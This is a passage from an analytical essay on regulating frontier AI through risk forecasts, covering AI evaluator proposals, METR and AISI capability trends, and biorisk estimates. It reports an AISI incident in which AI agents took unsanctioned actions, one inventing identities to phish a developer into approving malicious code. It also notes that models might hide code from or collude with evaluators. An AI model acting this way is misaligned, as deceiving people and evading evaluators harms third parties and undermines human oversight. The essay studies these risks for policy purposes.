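The economist Jason Abaluck goes much further in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). He proposes that AI models do the forecasting, and that development of more advanced models stop if the forecast risk is high enough. A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems, called evaluators, from leading AI models. The evaluators would have read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of specified disasters at 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, and the agency would follow the results on a dashboard.

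If the probability crossed a preset threshold, the agency would pause development and people would carry out a long audit. Work could resume only after the evaluators' estimate of the danger of resuming had fallen, so a company would know in advance what would end the pause.

The forecasts are conditional on the company carrying on as planned. If they were unconditional, an evaluator who knew that the agency would stop any dangerous model could truthfully report a low chance of disaster, and the agency would then see no reason to stop anything.

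Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a betting contract. In one example, the evaluators would assume that OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before 1 June 2028 without stronger protection against biological misuse. They would estimate the chance that, by 1 June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident anywhere in the world kills at least a million people and that access to GPT-7 is a substantial cause.

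Nobody yet knows whether AI models can make such forecasts. Abaluck reanalysed results from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting skill, and found that the best models of 2025–26 were about as good as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The comparison is indirect. People answered only one set of questions, in July 2024, so Abaluck connected the two periods using two older models that had answered some of the same later rounds as the newer ones. The test also used public questions, whereas the evaluators would be reading a company's private code.

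The proposal lists what researchers would have to show first:

- Evaluators with inside information can beat public forecasts of ordinary events, such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, or a company's value after a release.
- They can predict events closer to a disaster, such as lesser biosecurity failures or a model's success at persuading people to take costly actions.
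- They can beat superforecasters and prediction markets on the same questions.

One test in the second group would cover AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model made a small neural network train about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. Abaluck would repeat the exercise with larger models and see whether the evaluators could predict the speedup. Until the evaluators match superforecasters, the dashboard would also include less frequent forecasts by people.

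Even evaluators that passed all these tests would be hard to check once the rule was in force. If the agency blocked any release with a forecast risk above 5%, forecasts above 5% could not be tested, because the releases they describe would never happen. An evaluator that wrongly gave harmless models a 20% risk could keep them blocked for years, and no one could prove it wrong. The agency would have to rely on the evaluator's record with smaller, more frequent events and hope that its skill carries over to disasters.

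The threshold for action is also unsettled. Abaluck considers a 10% chance of human extinction within a year clearly enough for immediate action and leaves the rest to further study. The agency would also need a rule for combining several risks. Abaluck mentions using the largest one, but that could understate the danger. Five independent risks of 4% each would count as 4% under this rule, although the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%.

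Companies that feared a pause might hide information from the evaluators. Abaluck would punish deliberate concealment with large fines, the loss of permission to train models and, in some cases, criminal charges. AI models might also hide code or make deals with the evaluators. The agency could use evaluators from several sources and keep companies from learning which ones, but Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding code.

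To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run on isolated computers. The only outputs would be their probabilities and a sealed explanation of each for the regulator. This secrecy makes the objection about legitimacy harder to answer, because a hospital that wanted the blocked model would learn that an AI system had put the risk at 12% but could not read the explanation.

### Rules without dates

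An if-then commitment doesn't need a date. Holden Karnofsky argued for such commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. For example, a company might promise that if a test shows its model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model publicly until it has strong safeguards. People can agree to this promise whether they expect that ability in 2027 or 2040. If the ability never appears, the company never has to pay for the safeguards.

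The promise works only if the company finds out in time. In the earlier example of a company that tests every six months, the schedule was safe only if time horizons took at least three months to double. That calculation left out the time needed to build a safeguard. Suppose the company starts building when a test shows that its model has passed an alarm level, which lies below the danger level. In the worst case, the model passes the alarm level just after a test and the company learns of it a full interval later. The safeguard is ready in time only if

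doubling time ≥ (time between tests + time to build the safeguard) ÷ number of doublings from alarm to danger

An alarm at a time horizon of 10 hours comes three doublings before danger at 80 hours. If the company tests every three months and needs six months to build the safeguard, it may need nine months in total, so the doubling time must be at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 months. If time horizons double every two months instead, the model becomes dangerous after six months and the safeguard arrives after nine.

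The company can tolerate faster progress if it promises to stop development as soon as a test gives a warning. The building time then no longer counts, and the doubling time only has to be at least 3 ÷ 3 = 1 month. But the company might have to stop work for six months while its rivals continue, so a regulator would have to consider whether it would keep that promise.

Google DeepMind once planned to test after a fixed increase in computing power, which assumes a limit on progress per unit of computing rather than per month. All these rules therefore assume a maximum speed of progress. A regulator could require more frequent tests when the measured speed approaches that maximum. If the doubling time in the example fell to three and a half months, monthly tests would lower the shortest doubling time the rule allows for from 3 months to about 2.3.

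More frequent tests don't help if they measure the wrong thing. Abaluck objects that a capability confirmed by a test may be a poor guide to danger, or may appear only after models have become dangerous in a way nobody measured. Wright describes an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute that shows how this might happen. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in the institute's hacking tests took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities and sent phishing emails to get a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour. A commitment triggered only by a hacking score could have missed this behaviour, because an agent can deceive a stranger and still score below the threshold. Companies could add such incidents to their triggers, but only after imagining them or seeing one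 happen.

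## How accurate forecasts of AI capabilities have been

Rules that rely on tests assume that AI progress won't exceed a certain speed, and a forecast mandate assumes that someone can estimate that speed in advance. Since 2021, researchers have checked this by asking people to predict benchmark scores, usually one to three years ahead. Others have extended measured trends or written detailed scenarios. Very few of these forecasts concern anything like a systemic risk tier, and AI developers made hardly any of them.

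### Contests and expert panels

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who studies machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prize money for forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best scores as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt scored the first round in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

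The largest miss was on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best system scored 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025. On the day the first round closed, Google published a model that scored 50.3%, reaching the level forecast for 2025 three years early. The first-round forecast would have looked far better if Google had published the model a day later.

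On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, the forecasters expected 57% and the best system scored 68%. Both results fell in the far tail of the forecast distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on the fourth, which tests whether an image classifier still works on images altered to fool it.

Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, which may explain part of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score using software without that limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

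Some forecasters did much better the following year. Steinhardt registered forecasts in July 2022, and in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) he reports that the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Because Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, he could check it, and he found that he had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data.

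A larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the AI results that later occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
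| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts considered these results two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but still gave them an average probability of only about one in four. The superforecasters' forecasts were especially poor in the first stage of the tournament. They gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Google's model had reached 50% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt thinks they had missed that result.

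The same forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. So their errors on AI probably didn't come from a general habit of expecting slow technical progress.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on climate and weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the formula either. Many of these questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such a formula. Still, a regulator could compare a developer's forecasts with a line drawn through the developer's past test results, since the forecasts are worth requiring only if they are more informative than that line.

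### A one-year test in 2025

Forecasters were more accurate in a survey about 2025. The AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, collected predictions from 421 people, most of whom worked or studied in AI and expected fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
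|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters were seven points too high, though faulty questions in the test may have held scores down. Their largest miss was on hacking, where they expected models to gain 27 points and models gained 47. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. These respondents were partly predicting what companies would report, which can differ from what the companies' models can do.

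The survey also included questions about the risk levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which are close to what a mandate would cover. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its hacking level from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same change for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that it would raise the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. They give no evidence of skill, though three events are too few to show that the forecasters lacked it.

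According to Epoch AI, many respondents doubted that models would meaningfully help people without much training make such weapons. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. If a mandate lets companies define their own tiers, it also needs a rule for what happens to a forecast when a company drops the tier.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, that will question AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. In spring 2026, the institute asked what length of software task the best model could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of about 3.4 hours. In May, METR estimated one model's task length at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

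The panel's median would be right only if progress almost stopped for the rest of the year. If this measure doubled every seven months, one of the slower rates METR has estimated, it would reach nearly seven hours by the end of December. The panel answered in April and May, so some members had probably not seen the new result. That would excuse them, but their forecast would still have been nearly out of date within weeks.

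### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some well-known forecasts have instead overestimated the pace of progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed in the group's AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, an event the scenario placed one year away would take about 18 months.

In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score reached 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. The leading company in the scenario was worth $500 billion in June 2025, a value OpenAI had reached by October. AI also sped up research at AI companies less than the group had expected, mainly because the group had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

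The group averaged its results by category, because seven of its 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the overall grade. That grade was 65%, but it would have been 75% if the group had averaged the 15 predictions directly.

The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve counts as the forecast. The group had published a graph containing an error, and real time horizons grew at 66% of the speed it showed. They grew at 104% of the speed of the curve the group says its model should have produced. A developer could make the same kind of correction after a bad forecast, so a regulator would need to keep and score the original filing.

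AI 2027 was also a scenario, so its authors did not necessarily think it was the most likely outcome. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published it.

Kokotajlo attracted attention with a 2021 blog post predicting the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, says that he got almost everything right. Two of the misses it lists happened earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. This is a good record, but many people have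 written predictions about AI, and readers are more likely to remember one that came true.

In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, later than they had previously forecast. Nobody can score that forecast yet. The forecasters now think their earlier dates were too soon, but they could change their minds again.

People have also overestimated how quickly AI would affect the public. The median respondent to the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. But forecasts of AI's effects outside tests have not always been too high. Respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

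### Extending METR's trend

Trend extrapolation relies less on judgement, but the forecaster still has to choose which data to use. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced METR's time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on most of 170 software and research tasks, estimated how long the rest would take, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. They plotted these horizons against the models' release dates and found that the leading models' time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019.

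METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 is 196.5 days, but it falls to 130.8 days when METR uses only models released since 2023, and to 88.6 days for those since 2024. To turn a doubling time of *d* days into growth over a year, a forecaster calculates

growth over one year = 2^(365 ÷ *d*)

The table applies this to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025 to which METR gave a time horizon of 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours:

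| Data behind the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Best model a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 18 hours |
| Models since 2019, updated estimates | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Models since 2023, updated tasks | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Models since 2024, updated tasks | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

All four projections use METR's data, but the fastest is five times the slowest. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 ranges from about 3 to 12 hours. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

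Forecasts based on faster trends have been more accurate so far. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and METR gave it a time horizon of 94 minutes on the original tasks. By the time Claude Opus 4.5 came out seven months later, the 207-day doubling trend would have put the best model at about 200 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had also estimated a doubling time of 143 days from 2024 models alone, which would have put it at about 275 minutes. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the original tasks, but the range of its estimate was wide enough to include both projections.

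Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. If extended from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on the updated tasks, the trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024 would have put the best model's time horizon at about 8, 11 and 15 hours, respectively. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it cannot say how far the model exceeded the fastest trend.

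This success might not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) argues that growth since 2024 has been unusually fast because companies have rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of their computing power, companies can no longer increase that spending so quickly, so the article predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. The Mythos Preview result shows no sign of a slowdown, but METR will need longer tasks to tell whether one has begun.

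### What a time horizon leaves out

Extending the trend also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, for AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. A model therefore has to improve much less to go from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

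The recent trend in time horizons may look faster than it was because progress was easiest below 30 minutes. In METR's updated estimates, the best models' time horizons rose from about 5 minutes with GPT-4o in 2024 to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5. That is six doublings, more than two of them below 30 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, and the fast growth continued well above 30 minutes with Mythos Preview.

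Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks, so a forecast of a future model's time horizon could be wrong just because METR replaced some tasks. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the rest.

Raising the success rate a forecast requires from 50% to 80% can push its date back by more than a year. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is four to six times shorter than its 50% time horizon. A fivefold gap equals 2.3 doublings, which would take about 16 months if the time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about 7 months if it doubled every 88.6 days.

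Forecasts also depend on whose time the evaluators measure. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the software. The models performed about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. A trend measured in contractor hours would therefore give a company too early a date for when AI could replace its experienced staff.

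Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to estimate when AI could do tasks that take a person a month, and their central estimate was mid-2029. Their 80% range was only about two years wide, but it left out possible changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work, which they say account for most of their uncertainty.

### A hacking trend revised within months

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) estimates of time horizons for hacking show how quickly a trend can go out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

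AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with an 80% success rate. Starting from that level, the November estimate of the rate of progress would put the best model at 45 minutes after a year, and the February estimate would put it at 94. An agency that planned around 45 minutes would have had to roughly double that figure within three months, and would soon have found that 94 was too low as well.

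AISI doesn't present its trend as a prediction, and it warns that the latest models are too good for the test. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. A developer forecasting this measure would have to assume that AISI will keep the limit and find harder tasks soon enough to score the forecast.

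AISI's figures can also change without a new model. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated network attack that no model had previously completed. A forecast tied to release dates would miss an improvement like this.

### Why loss is easier to predict than a skill

Developers can predict a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, more reliably than what the model will be able to do. Loss averages over billions of words, so random errors largely cancel out. For models of one type, it usually follows a formula such as

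loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *E* is the error that no amount of computing can remove. Engineers estimate *E*, *A* and α from small models and use them to predict the loss of a large one. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times more computing power reduces the removable part of the loss by 11%, and the next tenfold increase reduces what remains by another 11%.

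A model's skill at a task can improve suddenly even when its loss falls smoothly. Suppose taking over a network requires 50 steps and a model has to get every one right. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the attack in 8% of attempts. At 98% per step it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 61%. A developer that expected 98% and got 99% would be wrong by one point on each step and by about 24 points on the attack. In real tasks, one mistake doesn't always make the attempt fail, because a model can notice and fix some of its mistakes, but its ability to do that is also hard to predict.

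An AI model's average performance across many skills is easier to predict than its performance at any one of them. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen used smaller models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times more computing power. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the combined score on a group of tasks, and by 18 for scores on individual tasks. Regulators usually care about individual skills, such as finding an unknown flaw in a hospital's software.

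A model's skills depend on its training data as well as on computing power. The Google model that surprised Steinhardt's forecasters had received extra training on a large amount of mathematical text. A forecast based only on computing power would have missed the effect of that training.

Other methods use models' release dates instead of computing power. *Forecasting frontier language model agent capabilities* (2025), by Govind Pimpale and colleagues, estimated models' general ability from their release dates, then used those estimates to predict benchmark scores. It predicted that the best AI agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. The median respondent to the 2025 survey predicted 88%, and the result was about 81%. Both forecasts were too high by almost the same amount, so a regulator that saw them agree could easily have trusted both too much.

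### What developers have predicted

No leading developer seems to have published a series of dated probabilities for dangerous capabilities and later scored them. This makes it hard to test one of the main arguments for a mandate, that companies can forecast their own models better than outsiders can.

Companies know some results before the public does. A participant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament wrote in a comment on *AI forecasting two years in* that he had skipped the MMLU questions because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Someone with that knowledge could have given an almost perfect forecast for 2023. But he knew the score because the model already existed, so this is weak evidence about whether OpenAI could have predicted the score before training, or the scores of models two generations later.

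Statements by company leaders are a poor substitute for a record of scored forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects public predictions and judges them, includes a claim by Elon Musk, who runs xAI, that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", meaning 2025. The collection marks this as mostly false, but notes that it is hard to judge because AI is much better at some things than others. Anthropic's vague prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon reach its deadline, and people may disagree about whether it came true, too.

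The EU's AI Office could start building the missing record of how accurate developers' forecasts are. It could compare the estimates it receives under the Code of Practice with what happened and with forecasts made by extending a simple trend. It would need several years of results, and estimates that include probabilities.

### How far ahead forecasts help

A developer should forecast the next few months much better than outsiders can if it has already trained the model or is close to finishing it. Outsiders have to rely on trends, and AISI's trend in AI hacking ability failed within months. Nobody seems to have scored enough short-range forecasts by developers to show how large their advantage is, though a regulator could collect this record faster than any other kind of forecasting record.

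Forecasts made one to two years ahead have been accurate enough to distinguish rapid progress from stagnation, but often too imprecise to determine when a safeguard must be ready. In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts for two of the five benchmarks were almost exact, but the median for the hacking benchmark predicted little more than half of the actual gain. METR's data support one-year projections that differ by a factor of five. A developer could honestly choose either end of that range, so officials need to see which data it used.

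Almost no long-range forecasts can be scored yet, and the dates they give differ widely. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the panel's question requires AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

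Accuracy on short-range forecasts doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on questions that have resolved was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 predicted that year's results about as well as people who expected this to happen later. Forecasters with very different views of the 2030s can make similar predictions about next year's benchmark results, and the next wave of tournament questions won't resolve until 2030.

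The accuracy of forecasts depends as much on what is being forecast as on how far ahead. Forecasters have had the most success with averages and with benchmarks that had a clear recent trend, and less with the capabilities that a mandate would cover. In 2025, they underestimated hacking scores and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which it did. In 2026, models again exceeded AISI's hacking trends. These cases suggest that official forecasts of dangerous skills are more likely to be too late than too early.

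That evidence is weaker than it looks, because several of the forecasts failed for the same reason. The Hypermind forecasts, Samotsvety's forecast and the superforecasters' first answers in the tournament all failed to anticipate Google's 2022 result on MATH, so they are not three independent failures. Researchers also tend to build benchmarks from problems that current models cannot solve, and they track the best score so far, which can never fall. When scores start near zero, forecasters have far more room to underestimate progress than to overestimate it.

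Forecasters learn from their mistakes. After the surprises of 2022, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd raised their forecasts and came close the following year. By 2025, forecasters were too high on one benchmark and nearly exact on two others. If a regulator moved every forecast six months earlier to correct for past errors, and developers had already moved their dates earlier in response to the same record, the error would be corrected twice.

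## Whether the date of a capability tells regulators about risk

If a developer correctly forecasts when its model will pass a virology test, a regulator learns when one barrier to misuse may fall. The regulator still doesn't know whether the model will help anyone make a virus, whether people who want to cause an epidemic can use it, or how many of them will try. These unknowns can leave the size of the risk uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more.

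### From a test score to harm

The table gives invented probabilities for the events that lead from a high test score to an epidemic within one year. Each is the probability of an event if everything above it has happened. The forecaster is 90% confident that the true figure lies within the range.

| Link | What has to happen | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | A model matches expert virologists on a written test | 90% | 85–95% |
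| Real-world ability | It helps untrained people enough to make a dangerous virus | 40% | 20–80% |
| Access | People who would misuse that help can get it | 30% | 15–60% |
| Intent | At least one of them makes a serious attempt | 3% | 0.3–30% |
| Safeguards | The attempt gets past DNA suppliers and the police | 20% | 10–40% |
| Damage | The virus causes a large epidemic | 20% | 10–40% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives a risk of 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700. To combine the ranges, the forecaster can express each as a factor by which the estimate might be too high or too low. The factor is about 1.06 for the test score, 10 for intent and 2 for each of the others. If the errors are independent, the squares of the logarithms add up:

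ln(combined factor) = √((ln 1.06)² + (ln 10)² + 4 × (ln 2)²) ≈ 2.7

The combined factor is about 15, so the risk could be from about 1 in 113,000 to 1 in 525. If the forecaster knew for certain that the model would pass the test, the factor would still be about 15. Knowing the exact probability of an attempt would cut the factor to 4. The range would be wider if the errors tended to go in the same direction, for example because a model that is better at laboratory advice is also better at helping an attacker avoid the police.

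The capability date still shows when the extra risk could begin, which may be enough to justify a cheap safeguard. To justify an expensive one, a regulator also needs to know roughly how large the extra risk is.

### Estimates for biological attacks

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a similar chain to estimate the chance that a person or very small group acting alone causes an epidemic. The baseline estimate is 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti then imagines AI that enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, the estimate rises to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. The capability raises the estimate about sevenfold, but the top of each range is at least 70 times the bottom.

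In Righetti's model, the number of people able to make such a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises by a smaller factor because most of the newly capable people have less biological training, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates.

Intent is especially hard to estimate. Past cases involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million people with science degrees, while a comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents suggests 0.1. Public records may also miss many plots. They list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than 10 people a year actually intended to use it. An AI developer has no special knowledge of how many people intend such attacks, though government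 agencies with secret intelligence might.

Righetti's estimates could still help a regulator make some decisions. Righetti puts the added risk at about 12,000 expected deaths a year and values them at roughly $100 billion. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the added risk. It would be worth the cost even if the true added risk were only a fiftieth of Righetti's estimate.

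The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk that humans would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 virologists.

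Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts' estimates also imply that safeguards could remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their models' refusals and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A regulator that knew only the date of the capability could therefore misjudge the risk by a factor of about three.

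The survey results are broadly similar to Righetti's, but this is weak confirmation because Righetti also co-wrote the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The questions also differ, since Righetti considered only attackers acting alone and counted epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths.

### A trial with novices

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that assessing biological risk from AI requires a sound account of how AI could increase that risk and a robust way to test the account. It found the existing studies immature and often speculative. Researchers have since run a much larger test of whether high scores translate into practical help.

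In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

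The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The available models included o3, which had already matched top virologists on the written test.

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered people's chances of success by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

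Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices may get better at using AI, and newer models may help them more. The trial also left out trained biologists, the group Righetti considers most likely to attempt an attack.

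Before the results came out, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Experts in the earlier survey had expected AI to pass the virology test years later than it did, but most forecasters in this study overestimated how much an AI that could pass the test would help a beginner.

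The same 77 people also estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, even though o3 had already reached the level that experts in the earlier survey had linked to a 1.5% risk. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, so the gap doesn't show that experts changed their minds. But a regulator that had adopted a rule equating that test score with a 1.5% risk would have found that the next panel disagreed.

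When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial results, 26 lowered their risk estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. They thought the risk would roughly double if a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without it. But they predicted that only 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

### Turning scores into probabilities

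Other researchers have asked experts to translate benchmark scores directly into risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied the step of a cyberattack on a large company in which criminals develop and install malicious software. Professional forecasters had given the criminals a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

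The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task were the hardest their AI model could solve. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly everything in the benchmark.

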